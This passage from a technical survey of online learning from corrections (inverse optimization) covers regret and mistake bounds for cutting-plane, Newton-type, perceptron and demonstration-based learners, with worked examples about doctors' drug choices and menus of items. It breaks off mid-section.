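If the agent's choice is not on the list, comparing it with each listed action gives a separate direction. The smallest width of K_t among these directions limits the loss, because only one listed action has to be good. K_t is at least that wide in the direction that belongs to the point matched to this scale, so the cut from that point shrinks the corresponding padded volume by at least 10 per cent.

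The total regret is of order d² log d and does not depend on T. But for ten attributes, 200d⁴ is two million points. Many of these points may share the same best action, which would shorten the list, but the list is not guaranteed to be short enough for a driver to read.

The same path helps in a version of the cutting-plane game where the adversary fixes v_t, up to its sign, before the query but keeps it hidden. The learner can then query one random point on the path, which is close to the right point with probability of order 1/d⁴. This gives an expected regret of order d⁵ log² d. This argument does not apply to single recommendations, where each point on the path could produce a different direction.

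### When the agent names only a better action

Drivers may not know the best route on the whole map. In the last variant that Gollapudi and colleagues study, the agent takes an action at least as good as everything on the learner's list, but not necessarily the best on the menu. The list must contain at least two actions, because if it had only one, the agent could always repeat it and the learner would learn nothing.

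The learner's method is to fill the list with random actions. It lists the best action under its current query first, and adds H − 1 actions drawn at random from the menu. If the menu has A actions, the best one is among the random ones with probability (H − 1)/A, and the agent must then return an action that is just as good. The other rounds do no harm, because any action better than the learner's first one still gives a valid cut. On average, the learner therefore needs A/(H − 1) times as long to learn the same amount, and regret is of order

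A/(H − 1) · d log T.

This bound applies even if the agent always takes the first action on the list. With 21 drugs on the menu and 5 on the list, the extra factor is about 5, but the bound is useless for a map with millions of routes.

Some dependence on the size of the menu is unavoidable. In Gollapudi and colleagues' example, the menu never changes. It contains a safe action worth 0.2, a best action worth 0.8, and other actions worth at most 0.08 each, whose number grows exponentially with d. The agent returns the safe action until the learner lists the best one. Until then, the learner finds out only that the best action was not on its list, so it has to search the menu almost blindly and loses at least 0.6 in each round. Its expected regret is exponential in d, even with lists of exponential length.

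The preference perceptron of Shivaswamy and Joachims also learns from actions that are better than the recommended one but not necessarily the best, and its √T bound does not depend on the size of the menu. But if the learner recommends the safe action and the agent repeats it, the agent provides none of the possible 0.6 improvement, so each such round adds to the slack in the bound.

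## Newton-type updates and the lower bound, 2025 to early 2026

The cutting-plane methods lowered regret to order d log T, but each correction adds a constraint to the set of objectives they search, so later rounds take longer. Gradient descent takes the same time in every round but has regret of order √T. In January 2025, Sakaue and colleagues achieved regret of order d log T without the rounds slowing down. Their method takes gradient steps but shortens them in directions that earlier corrections had already explored. They also proved a lower bound on regret that grows with the number of attributes.

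### A loss with curvature

Gradient descent assigns each candidate w the linear loss ⟨w, g_t⟩ in round t, where g_t = x̂_t − x_t is the recommendation minus the correction. Regret can be much smaller than √T when the losses are curved. In 2007, Hazan, Agarwal and Kale proved that the online Newton step has regret of order d log T if every loss is exp-concave, meaning that its curvature in any direction is at least a fixed multiple of its squared slope in that direction. The theorem does not apply to linear losses because they have no curvature.

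Sakaue and colleagues therefore add a quadratic term. Under unit-ball scaling, their surrogate loss is

f_t(w) = −s/8 + s²/64, where s = ⟨ŵ_t − w, g_t⟩.

At the learner's own estimate, s and the surrogate loss are both zero. At w*, s equals the round's term in the symmetrized regret, ⟨ŵ_t − w*, g_t⟩, or a_t for short. By the half-space inequality, a_t is at least the round's actual loss, so it is never negative. It is also at most 4, because ŵ_t − w* and g_t each have length at most 2. So a_t² ≤ 4a_t, and

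f_t(w*) ≤ −a_t/8 + a_t/16 = −a_t/16.

The learner's surrogate loss therefore exceeds that of w* by at least a_t/16 in every round. The online Newton step keeps the total excess at order d log T, and regret is at most 16 times this excess. When the trainee proposed drug A and the senior doctor preferred B, a_t was 0.24 and the surrogate loss of w* was about −0.029.

The argument depends on a_t never being negative. In the inverse problem, the sum of the squares of a_t is at most four times the sum of a_t. In online linear optimization with unrelated losses, the corresponding terms can be positive in some rounds and negative in others, so the sum of their squares can grow in proportion to T while their sum stays small.

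### The metric and its determinant

The gradient of f_t at the learner's estimate is g_t/8, which has the same direction as the gradient of the linear loss. The online Newton step differs from gradient descent in how it turns this gradient into a step. It keeps a d × d matrix H_t, the metric, which records how much the learner has explored each direction. With constants that keep the proof short, the learner starts from ŵ_1 = 0 and H_0 = 4I, where I is the identity matrix, and updates

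H_t = H_{t−1} + g_t g_tᵀ,

ŵ_{t+1} = Π_t(ŵ_t − 4H_t⁻¹g_t).

If the new estimate lies outside the unit ball, the Mahalanobis projection Π_t replaces it with the point in the ball that minimizes vᵀH_t v, where v is the difference between that point and the estimate.

Suppose all corrections so far differ from the recommendations by vectors of length 2 along the same line. After n of them, the metric along that line is 4 + 4n, so the nth step has length 8/(4 + 4n) = 2/(n + 1) before any projection. The first step has length 1 and the hundredth about 0.02. The first correction at right angles to the line would still produce a step of length 1. Gradient descent tuned for 10,000 rounds moves by 0.01 both along the line and at right angles to it.

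As for gradient descent, the proof follows the squared distance from the estimate to w*, now measured in the current metric. Since the projection cannot increase this distance, expanding the square gives

‖ŵ_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖ŵ_t − w*‖² − 8a_t + 16q_t, where q_t = g_tᵀH_t⁻¹g_t

and both squared distances use the metric H_t. The switch from H_{t−1} to H_t has already increased the squared distance from ŵ_t to w* by a_t², which plays the same role as the quadratic term in the surrogate loss. Since a_t ≤ 4, this increase cancels at most half of the −8a_t. The squared distance is at most 4 at the start and never negative, so adding up all the rounds gives

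R_T ≤ a_1 + … + a_T ≤ 1 + 4(q_1 + … + q_T).

The determinant of the metric limits the sum of the q_t. Adding g_t g_tᵀ to the metric multiplies its determinant by 1/(1 − q_t), and q_t ≤ ln(1/(1 − q_t)). The logarithms add up over the run, so

q_1 + … + q_T ≤ ln(det H_T / det H_0).

Each round adds at most 4 to the sum of the metric's eigenvalues, which starts at 4d. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and for a given sum this product is largest when they are all equal. So det H_T is at most (4 + 4T/d)ᵈ, while det H_0 is 4ᵈ. Therefore

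R_T ≤ 1 + 4d ln(1 + T/d).

The argument still uses volume. The vectors v with vᵀH_t v ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det H_t). But the ellipsoid need not contain w* or fit around the set of possible objectives, so the learner does not have to compute that set. The factor of log T appears because the steps in a direction shrink only like 1/n. In the example with a single line, q_n is 1/(n + 1), and these terms sum to about ln T. Cai and colleagues removed this factor in September 2026 by changing how fast the metric grows.

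With ten attributes, the bound for the Newton-type update is about 460 after a million rounds, compared with 2,000 for gradient descent. After a hundred million rounds, it is about 650, compared with about 20,000. With a hundred attributes, gradient descent still has the smaller bound after a million rounds, 2,000 compared with about 3,700.

The saving in computation is far larger. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the centroid method of Gollapudi and colleagues needs on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round, which is 10¹⁴ for ten attributes and a thousand rounds. The online Newton step needs on the order of d² operations for the metric and d³ for the projection, or about a thousand for ten attributes. Both methods must also find the best action on the menu once per round. The online Newton step was the first method with logarithmic regret whose computation per round does not depend on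 T. The 2025 paper contains no experiments, but a 2026 follow-up tested the method.

### Dropping the projection

With many attributes, the projection becomes the slowest part of the update. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) showed that the learner does not need the projection. Since the length of an estimate does not affect the recommendations, keeping the estimate in the unit ball has no practical benefit. The proof for the online Newton step requires a short estimate only to ensure a_t ≤ 4.

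The new algorithm, which Sakaue calls CoRectron, works with the differences δ_t = x_t − x̂_t between corrections and recommendations. Let S_t be their sum after t rounds. The preference perceptron of 2012 used S_t itself as its estimate. CoRectron multiplies this sum by the inverse of the metric:

ŵ_{t+1} = H_t⁻¹S_t, with H_t = λI + δ_1δ_1ᵀ + … + δ_tδ_tᵀ.

The positive number λ controls how cautious the early estimates are. The same ŵ_{t+1} also solves a regression problem, minimizing λ‖w‖² plus the sum of (1 − ⟨w, δ_s⟩)² over all past rounds s. The learner is therefore looking for a short vector under which each correction scores about 1 higher than the recommendation it replaced. Unlike the refitting methods that the adversary defeated earlier, this method does not require the vector to explain every past choice.

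The proof no longer follows the distance to w*. Regret is exactly ⟨w*, S_T⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R_T² ≤ (w*ᵀH_T w*) · (S_TᵀH_T⁻¹S_T).

The second factor is small because each recommendation is optimal under the learner's estimate. In round t, this factor grows by

(μ + 2ν − ν²)/(1 + μ), where μ = δ_tᵀH_{t−1}⁻¹δ_t and ν = ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩.

Since x̂_t scores at least as high as x_t under ŵ_t, ν is never positive. The growth is therefore at most μ/(1 + μ), which equals δ_tᵀH_t⁻¹δ_t, the quantity q_t from the previous proof. So the logarithm of the determinant bounds the second factor too, and with λ = 4 the bound is L = d ln(1 + T/d).

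The first factor equals λ‖w*‖² plus the sum of the squared losses. Each loss is between 0 and 2, so the sum of the squares is at most 2R_T, and

R_T² ≤ (4 + 2R_T)L, which implies R_T ≤ 2L + 2√L.

The table compares this bound with those of the earlier methods. The last column omits constants and the search for the best action on the menu.

| Method | Regret bound | Bound for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 | Operations per round |
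|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2√T | 2,000 | d |
| Centroid of the padded set | 19d ln(2T) + 100d | 3,750 | d⁵T³ |
| Online Newton step | 1 + 4d ln(1 + T/d) | 460 | d³ |
| Second-order perceptron | 2L + 2√L | 250 | d² |

Each correction changes the metric by a single product δ_tδ_tᵀ, so the learner can update the metric's inverse directly in on the order of d² operations. Sakaue compares CoRectron with LightONS, a recent variant of the online Newton step that projects in only about √(T log T) rounds. With a thousand attributes, a million rounds and projections that take d³ operations, the ordinary online Newton step needs about 10¹⁵ operations, LightONS about 5 × 10¹² and CoRectron about 10¹². CoRectron also works unchanged when agents sometimes choose inferior actions.

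CoRectron extends the second-order perceptron, which Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile introduced in 2005 for binary classification. In that setting, each menu contains two opposite vectors and the loss is the number of mistakes. The known mistake bounds depend on how clearly w* separates the classes, and can be arbitrarily large if some examples lie very close to the boundary. Mistakes on those examples add almost nothing to regret, as in the bisection example, so the regret bound needs no assumption about separation.

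### Weights that depend on the patient

A senior doctor may weigh side effects more heavily for older patients, so a single fixed vector of weights would not explain the doctor's choices. If each weight is a linear function of known facts about the patient, the objective is still linear in the products of drug attributes and patient facts, and the learner treats each product as an attribute. With four drug attributes and ten facts, w* has forty entries, and the regret bound applies with d = 40.

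Sakaue also covers weights that depend non-linearly on the facts, using kernels, which implicitly give each action possibly infinitely many attributes. The bound then replaces d with an effective dimension, which counts the directions in which past differences between corrections and recommendations are large compared with λ. This dimension can be small even with infinitely many attributes. Round t takes on the order of t² operations, compared with t³ for a typical projection, so the kernel version becomes slow on long runs.

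In the experiments, simulated users picked five items out of ten, and ten changing facts determined how much they valued each item. The linear version therefore had a hundred hidden weights. Over 10,000 rounds, averaged over ten random repetitions, CoRectron's lowest total regret was less than half that of either the online Newton step or gradient descent, which were roughly tied. Gradient descent ran fastest, and CoRectron ran faster than the online Newton step at every setting.

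Each method has a parameter that controls how cautious its updates are, and Sakaue tried values from a thousandth to a thousand times the theoretical recommendation. CoRectron's regret stayed low throughout and was lowest at a thousandth of the recommended λ. The other two methods did much worse when their updates were not cautious enough, and the online Newton step also slowed down there because it had to project more often. At its best setting, though, it never projected. In these tests, removing the projection mainly helped the learner stay fast without careful tuning, and the lower regret came from the different update.

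With non-linear preferences and 1,000 rounds, the kernel version of CoRectron had slightly lower regret than a kernel version of the online Newton step. All the linear methods did much worse. The facts were random in every experiment, so the results do not show how the methods compare when an adversary chooses the facts.

### An unavoidable loss

Sakaue and colleagues prove the lower bound by testing each attribute once. Sakaue later adapted their construction to unit-ball scaling, where it takes only a few lines.

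Before the first round, the adversary tosses a fair coin for each attribute to set its weight to +1/√d or −1/√d, so w* has length one. In round i, the menu contains two actions, e_i and −e_i. The first has one unit of attribute i and nothing else, and the second has minus one unit. The agent prefers e_i if weight i is positive and −e_i if it is negative.

Earlier corrections reveal the signs of the earlier weights but nothing about weight i, so any learner, even a randomized or improper one, makes a wrong recommendation with probability one half. A wrong recommendation loses 2/√d, so the expected loss is 1/√d per round and √d over the first d rounds. Since this is an average over all sign patterns, for every learner there is some pattern with expected loss at least √d. After round d, the adversary can keep repeating the first menu. Losses are never negative, so the bound holds for every T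 ≥ d.

With a hundred attributes, each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the learner loses 0.2 in about half of the first hundred rounds, for a total of about 10. The loss stops after d rounds, as in the similar example by Shivaswamy and Joachims, so the bound does not show that regret must keep growing with T. Sakaue and colleagues adapted the cone method of Besbes and colleagues to get a finite bound for two attributes. They left open whether the log T factor was necessary for larger d.

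The same construction gives a larger lower bound if w* can be any vector in the cube with entries between −1 and 1. The adversary then sets each weight to +1 or −1, and the expected loss rises to 1 per round and d in total. As with Dewasurendra's bound of d/2, the difference comes only from the length of w*. Cai and colleagues express both results for the cutting-plane game as a loss of at least √d times the maximum length of w*, which is 1 for the unit ball and √d for the cube.

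This explains why the papers' lower bounds differ. Sakaue and colleagues give a lower bound of Bd/4, where B limits the loss in a single round. They keep w* in a cube and use long line segments as menus, so each of the d rounds loses B/4 on average, however many attributes there are. On that scale, their upper bound of order Bd log T exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of order log T, as their abstract notes. Under unit-ball scaling, the upper bound is still of order d log T but the lower bound is √d, so the gap grows by a further factor of √d. Later in 2026, Gupta and colleagues reached an upper bound of 13√d, which shows that √d is the right order on this scale.

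### Telling the learner how much it lost

Cai and colleagues show that some regret is unavoidable even if the learner is told how much value each recommendation lost, which it normally never finds out. They consider a version of the cutting-plane game in which the adversary must reveal this loss at the end of each round.

For the lower bound, the adversary sees the query in round j before setting weight j. It gives the weight size 1/√d and the opposite sign to entry j of the query, or either sign if that entry is zero. It then answers with the direction of attribute j, with the same sign as the weight. The loss is 1/√d plus the absolute value of entry j of the query, so it is at least 1/√d in each of the d rounds. If the loss is revealed, the learner can work out the exact value of weight j, but the adversary never tests that weight again.

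The revealed loss does help the learner in other ways. After a query p_t and an answer v_t, the learner can calculate ⟨w*, v_t⟩ exactly by adding the loss to ⟨p_t, v_t⟩. Under Cai and colleagues' rule, the learner queries the shortest vector that agrees with all the inner products calculated so far.

Suppose w* is (0.6, 0.8), the senior doctor's weights. The learner first queries (0, 0) because it has no information yet. If the adversary answers with the direction (1, 0), the loss is 0.6, and the learner learns the first weight and queries (0.6, 0). If the adversary then answers with (0, 1), the loss is 0.8, and the learner learns the second weight. The total loss is 1.4, just below √2 ≈ 1.414.

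The total loss is at most √d. The shortest consistent vector is the projection of w* onto the span of the directions received so far, so the missing part of w* is perpendicular to that span. If a new direction lies in the span, the loss is zero. Otherwise the span gains a dimension, which can happen at most d times, so at most d losses are nonzero. By Pythagoras' theorem, a round with loss r_t reduces the squared length of the missing part by at least r_t². This squared length starts at no more than 1, so the squared losses sum to at most 1. The losses therefore sum to at most √d, with equality when d of them each equal 1/√d.

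The best possible guarantee for the game with revealed losses is therefore exactly √d. Some loss is unavoidable because the learner must guess before seeing each answer. The adversary can use each of the d directions to cause a loss once, even if the learner remembers every answer.

The rule also works for recommendations, because regret is at most twice the total loss in the game. If the senior doctor reported how much worse each proposal was, a trainee weighing a hundred attributes could keep the total loss below 20 over a career. Without these reports, the second-order perceptron's bound for a million patients is about 1,900.

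## When the number of mistakes is finite, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, every known regret bound for general menus either grew with T or was exponential in d. Researchers first avoided both problems by restricting the menus. Some of these restrictions also limit the number of mistakes, which is impossible on general menus, as the bisection example showed. The restrictions still matter after the 13√d bound of Gupta and colleagues because that bound covers only regret.

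### A gap around the agent's objective

In January 2025, Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya assumed that for some fixed Δ > 0, every action x on every menu satisfies

⟨w*, x_t − x⟩ ≥ Δ‖x_t − x‖.

Every other action must be worse than the best one by at least Δ times the distance between them, where Δ is a fixed positive number. When the senior doctor preferred drug B to drug A, the difference in value was 0.12 and the drugs were 0.85 apart, so Δ can be at most 0.12/0.85, or about 0.14. In the bisection example, the two actions stay two units apart while their difference in value shrinks to zero, so no positive Δ works.

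The analysis starts from the suboptimality loss, which is the value the agent would have given up if the learner's estimate were correct. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya show that it belongs to the Fenchel–Young losses, a family that also includes the squared and logistic losses. Each loss in the family comes from a function Ω of the actions:

L(w; x) = Ω*(w) + Ω(x) − ⟨w, x⟩, where Ω*(w) is the largest value of ⟨w, x′⟩ − Ω(x′) over all x′.

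If Ω is zero on the menu and infinite elsewhere, then Ω*(w) is the value of the best action on the menu, and L is the suboptimality loss. For every Fenchel–Young loss, the predicted action minus the observed one is a subgradient. Here that subgradient is g_t = x̂_t − x_t, so its length is the distance in the gap condition.

The learner uses a relative of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes to the gradients it has seen. Let a_t = ⟨ŵ_t − w*, g_t⟩ again be a round's term in the symmetrized regret, and A the sum of these terms. Under unit-ball scaling, the method guarantees

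A ≤ 8√2 · √(‖g_1‖² + … + ‖g_T‖²).

The gap condition limits the right-hand side. Since a_t is at least the round's loss, it is at least Δ‖g_t‖, and it is at most 4. So ‖g_t‖² ≤ a_t²/Δ² ≤ 4a_t/Δ². Substituting this gives A ≤ 8√2 · √(4A/Δ²), and therefore A ≤ 512/Δ². The bound does not depend on T or d, and the learner doesn't need to know Δ.

The dependence on Δ can be improved. Because ‖g_t‖ is at most 2, we have ‖g_t‖² ≤ 2‖g_t‖ ≤ 2a_t/Δ, and the same argument then gives A ≤ 256/Δ. For Δ = 0.1, this lowers the bound from 51,200 to 2,560.

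The condition holds, for example, if w* and all actions have integer entries and the best action is always unique. The best action's value then exceeds every other action's by at least 1, so Δ is at least 1 divided by the largest distance between two actions on the same menu. For other objectives, the condition holds if w* is at least Δ away from every objective at which the agent's choice would change. Oki and Sakaue object that over a long run, some menu may well have such an objective very close to w*.

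The theorem does not limit the number of mistakes. Suppose that after one large correction, each menu offers two actions half as far apart as the previous two. The gap condition can still hold, because it compares the difference in value between two actions with the distance between them. But the later corrections may be too small, even combined, to outweigh the first, and the learner then repeats the same mistake forever. This can't happen if different actions are always at least one unit apart. Each mistake then loses at least Δ, so the number of mistakes is at most the regret divided by Δ.

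### Menus where only the order of the weights matters

Oki and Sakaue's result of February 2026 does not require a gap. In their setting, each attribute counts the units of one item that an action contains, and the weight w*(i) is the value of a unit of item i. Let e_i be the vector with one unit of item i and nothing else. A menu of integer vectors is M-convex if, for any x and y on the menu and any item i of which x contains more than y, there is an item j of which x contains less than y such that x − e_i + e_j and y + e_i − e_j are both on the menu. This is called the exchange property.

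Suppose a film club picks three films from those showing this week, and the menu contains every set of three. Given two different sets, we can swap a film found only in the first for one found only in the second, and both sets will still have three films. Spanning trees, which are sets of cables that connect all the towns in a network without forming a loop, have the same property. Removing a cable from one tree splits the towns into two groups. Any other tree that lacks this cable has one that reconnects the groups and can be swapped for it, leaving both as spanning trees.

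On an M-convex menu, an action is best exactly when no single swap improves it, so each choice reveals comparisons between pairs of items. If the club chooses films A, B and C when D and E are also showing, then each of A, B and C is worth at least as much as either D or E. The choice doesn't show which of A, B and C is worth most.

If no two items have the same value, this leads to a simple learner. The learner keeps a list of all pairs whose order it knows, sorts the items in any order consistent with the list, and gives them different weights in that order. It then recommends the best action under these weights.

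Every mistake adds at least one pair to the list. If it added none, the learner's weights would already correctly rank every pair that a swap could exchange, so the agent's choice would also be best under the learner's weights. An M-convex menu has only one best action when all the weights differ, so the learner would have recommended that choice. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the number of pairs, d(d − 1)/2, and total regret is at most of order d² if the regret in each round is bounded by a constant. The adversary can still make two items almost equal in value, but the near-tie cannot cause a mistake once the learner knows their order.

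Oki and Sakaue reduce the bound to order d log d by choosing the weights more carefully. The learner uses the centroid of all weight vectors with entries between 0 and 1 that agree with the list. A mistake reveals a pair that the centroid ranked wrongly, and by Grünbaum's theorem the new constraint removes at least 1/e of the volume. The volume cannot shrink forever, because the cube of weight vectors splits into d! equal pieces, one for each order of the items, and the piece with the agent's order always survives. After K mistakes,

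(1 − 1/e)ᴷ ≥ 1/d!, so K ≤ ln(d!)/0.459.

For 20 items, this allows 92 mistakes, compared with 190 for the sorting method. For 100 items, the numbers are 793 and 4,950.

However, approximating the centroid with a random walk takes on the order of d⁶ log d log T operations per round, ignoring smaller factors, compared with d² for sorting. In simulations with 20 items, the agent chose five of the ten available in each round. Over 5,000 rounds, the total loss was 1.6 for sorting, 1.2 for the centroid method with its longest random walks, 3.5 for the online Newton step and 4.8 for gradient descent. With only five trials, the confidence intervals for sorting and the centroid method overlap. Sorting was about 100 times faster than the centroid method.

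An adversary can force any learner to make on the order of d log d mistakes. It ranks the items at random and then offers menus of two items, inserting one item at a time into a sorted list by binary search. Each answer is nearly a fair coin toss, so any learner is wrong at least a third of the time. Sorting 20 items takes at least 61 comparisons on average, so the learner makes at least 20 mistakes on average. For regret, Oki and Sakaue's lower bound is only of order d.

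The main limitation is that every item needs its own weight. If the club values films for a few shared attributes, such as length and humour, the menus are generally not M-convex in those attributes. The learner can ignore the attributes and learn a value for each film, but then d is the number of films.

### The perceptron's margin bound

For other menus, the finite bounds on mistakes use an argument from around 1960 about the perceptron. This algorithm sorts vectors into two classes by the sign of their inner product with a weight vector, which it corrects after each mistake. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits Novikoff with the first bound based on a margin, in 1962. The version in *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (2011) assumes that every vector has length at most R, and that there is a vector u whose inner product with each of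 them has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least ξ. The perceptron then makes at most R²‖u‖²/ξ² mistakes.

The argument carries over to the preference perceptron of 2012, which adds x_t − x̂_t to its estimate after each mistake. Suppose some vector w̄ of length at most one scores the agent's choice at least γ higher than every other action on every menu. Each mistake then increases the estimate's inner product with w̄ by at least γ. After K mistakes, this inner product is at least γK, but the estimate's length is at most 2√K, as in the proof of the √T bound. So γK ≤ 2√K, and

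K ≤ 4/γ².

With γ = 0.1, the learner makes at most 400 mistakes, however long it runs. Such a bound does not depend on the dimension, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out for the original perceptron. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for choosing among several classes, 2R²/γ². The factor of 2 arises because each mistake changes the weights of two classes, the correct one and the one the learner chose.

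The vector w̄ does not have to be w*. Suppose an agent values two items at 0.501 and 0.499 and always chooses the first over the second. The agent's own margin is only 0.002, but the vector (1, 0) explains the same choices with a margin of 1. A nearly indifferent agent is therefore not necessarily hard to learn from.

### Integer menus

Kitaoka calls γ a uniform margin and w̄ its witness, and proved in September 2026 that a uniform margin exists if every action has integer entries, each attribute's range is bounded across all menus, and the agent's best action is always unique. Drug scores between 0 and 1 with one decimal place qualify, because multiplying them by ten makes them integers.

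Only finitely many differences x_t − x are possible on such menus. Each has a positive value under w*, so the smallest of these values is positive and w* is itself a witness. Its margin may be tiny, however, so Kitaoka looks for the best witness and bounds its margin in terms of the attributes' ranges alone. Among vectors of length at most one, the best margin equals the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the differences. The corners of this hull are integer vectors, so a plane through them has an equation ⟨a, z⟩ = c in which c and all the entries of a are integers. If the plane separates the hull from the origin, c is at least 1 and the distance is at least 1/‖a‖. The entries of a are determinants of bounded integers, which limits its length. The result is

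γ ≥ 1/(2M)ᵈ⁻¹,

where M is the length of the vector that lists the range of each attribute. With ten yes-or-no attributes, M is √10 and the guaranteed margin is about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

The uniqueness assumption holds for every objective except those with ties, which have measure zero. But one can easily imagine an agent who values two items exactly equally.

Kitaoka's proof applies to gradient descent and the online Newton step, and allows any bounded, closed and convex set of candidate objectives. After a mistake, ⟨ŵ_t, g_t⟩ ≥ 0 because x̂_t is best under the estimate, and ⟨w̄, g_t⟩ ≤ −γ because of the margin. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

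⟨ŵ_t − w̄, g_t⟩ ≥ γ.

The regret proofs for both methods limit the sum of such terms, and w̄ can take the place of w* in them. If the learner updates only after mistakes, the number of mistakes K also takes the place of T. Let D be the largest distance between two candidate objectives and L the largest distance between the agent's choice and another action on the same menu. Then

- for gradient descent, γK ≤ √2 · LD√K, so K ≤ 2L²D²/γ²;
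- for the online Newton step, γK ≤ LD(1 + d ln(1 + K/d)), so K is at most of order (dLD/γ) log(LD/γ).

Each mistake adds γ to the left-hand side, while the right-hand side grows more and more slowly, so K must be finite. The only change gradient descent needs is to shrink its steps with the number of mistakes instead of the number of rounds. The online Newton step needs no modification, because a correct recommendation changes neither its estimate nor its metric. Kitaoka credits Sun, Liu and Li with bringing a perceptron-type argument like this one to inverse optimization in 2023.

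The regret bound again comes from comparing the learner's estimates with w*, now with K in place of T. For the online Newton step, log K replaces log T in the bound. On integer menus, K may be exponential in d, so log K can contribute another factor of d. The table gives the order of the bounds when the candidates form the unit ball.

| Method | Mistakes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 4ᵈM²ᵈ | 2ᵈMᵈ⁺¹ |
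| Online Newton step | d²2ᵈMᵈ log(2M) | d²M log(2M) |

With ten yes-or-no attributes, the regret bound for the online Newton step is about 770 after conversion to unit-ball scaling. It is smaller than the earlier log T bound only after about two billion rounds. The bound on the number of mistakes is about 39 billion.

M-convex menus have much larger margins. If the agent ranks five items, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the same order explain every choice with a margin of at least 0.1. In general, evenly spaced weights that sum to one give a margin of 2/(d(d − 1)). On these menus, the online Newton step has regret of order Ld log(dL), close to Oki and Sakaue's bound, and does not need to compute a centroid. Its mistake bound is higher than theirs, of order Ld^(5/2) log(dL) for the unit ball.

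### As the margin shrinks

The guarantees weaken at different rates as the margin shrinks. The next table shows the bounds for ten attributes under unit-ball scaling.

| Margin γ | Gradient descent: mistakes | Gradient descent: regret | Newton step: mistakes | Newton step: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,200 | 320 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 0.01 | 320,000 | 3,200 | 54,000 | 540 |
| 0.001 | 32,000,000 | 32,000 | 730,000 | 720 |

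If the margin is ten times smaller, the online Newton step's mistake bound is more than ten times larger, but its regret bound increases by only about 180.

A learner can avoid most of this increase in mistakes by using the ellipsoid method of 2017. With a uniform margin, the learner can cut after every mistake and no longer needs the agent to report which losses exceed ε. Any vector w with ⟨w, x_t − x̂_t⟩ ≥ 0 survives the cut, and under unit-ball scaling this includes every vector within γ/4 of w̄/2. The ellipsoid therefore always contains a ball of radius γ/4, and the volume argument from 2017 gives

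K ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4/γ).

This is the earlier bound on ε-mistakes with γ in place of ε, but it applies to every mistake. For ten attributes, it allows 811 mistakes at γ = 0.1 and 1,824 at γ = 0.001. On integer menus, the logarithm of 1/γ is at most of order d log(2M), so the number of mistakes is polynomial in d. For ten yes-or-no attributes, the bound falls from 39 billion to about 4,000. Each update still takes on the order of d² operations.

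## Regret that stops growing with the horizon, August and September 2026

In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues left open whether any learner could keep its total regret on arbitrary menus below a polynomial in d, regardless of the number of rounds. Dewasurendra answered this in August 2026 with a bound of order d, but the learner is far too slow to use. A month later, Cai and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order by slightly changing the Newton-type updates, using about d² operations per round.

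### Learning from correct demonstrations

Dewasurendra's method comes from research on learning to answer questions that have more than one correct answer. A mathematics problem, for example, can have millions of valid solutions that differ in method or wording. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that answers each question and then sees one correct answer, but does not find out whether its own answer was also correct. They argue that developers face this problem in supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns from questions with expert-written answers. The trainee who learns from the senior doctor faces the same problem.

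Joshi and colleagues assume that the learner has a finite list of possible marking schemes, each of which determines which answers are correct, and that one of them is true. They show that maximizing likelihood, the standard method in fine-tuning, can fail here. Suppose the list has two schemes, one that accepts only 0 for every question and one that accepts both 0 and 1. If the first is true, every demonstrated answer is 0, which fits both schemes. A learner that maximizes likelihood reproduces 0 on the questions it has seen but may answer 1 on all the others.

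A majority vote avoids this error. The learner gives the answer that most of the remaining schemes accept, then drops every scheme that rejects the demonstrated answer. But it can learn very slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 schemes and each question has two possible answers. The true scheme accepts only the second answer, one false scheme accepts only the first, and the rest accept both. The vote is tied, and if the learner picks the first answer, it is wrong. The demonstration then eliminates only the one false scheme that rejects the second answer, so the learner can make 999 mistakes.

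Joshi and colleagues fix this by weighting the schemes. The learner still drops each scheme that rejects the demonstrated answer, but it also doubles the weight of each scheme that accepts that answer and rejects the learner's own. It does this in every round, without knowing whether its answer was wrong. In the example, the true scheme has twice the weight of the others after the first mistake, so the learner picks the second answer from then on. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of schemes, so with 1,000 schemes, the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

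If the learner may give k answers and only one needs to be correct, the base of the logarithm rises to k + 1. With 1,000 schemes and nine answers per question, the learner makes at most three mistakes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that giving at least two answers also removes the need for extra demonstrations when the demonstrator is not always right.

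The same rule applies to linear objectives if each scheme accepts the best actions on a menu under one vector w. If a computer stores each of the d weights in 32 bits, there are 2³²ᵈ possible vectors. If w* is one of them, the learner makes at most 32d mistakes, whatever the menus. But the bisection example shows that no such limit holds for arbitrary real weights. The learner could also delete every scheme on a finite list that omits w*, because even a vector very close to w* can rank two nearly equal actions in the wrong order. Joshi and colleagues left continuous classes like this one as an open question.

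### Tests at every scale

Dewasurendra's solution is to let each candidate vector tolerate small differences in value, with many different tolerances in use at once. Under unit-ball scaling, define the gap of an action x on the menu X_t under a vector w as

g_w(x) = ½ (max over x′ in X_t of ⟨w, x′⟩ − ⟨w, x⟩).

This is the suboptimality loss for x, halved so that it lies between 0 and 1. Under w*, the correction's gap is zero and the recommendation's gap is half the round's loss. If two vectors are at most ε apart, any action's gaps under them differ by at most ε.

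For each scale j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner sets the tolerance ε_j = 2^(−j−1). It then lists at most (3/ε_j)ᵈ vectors such that every vector in the unit ball is within ε_j of one on the list. Each listed vector w defines a test, which accepts an action x if g_w(x) ≤ ε_j and rejects it otherwise. The tests at scale j start with equal weights that add up to 2^(−j), so the starting weights across all scales add up to 1.

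Each round runs as follows.

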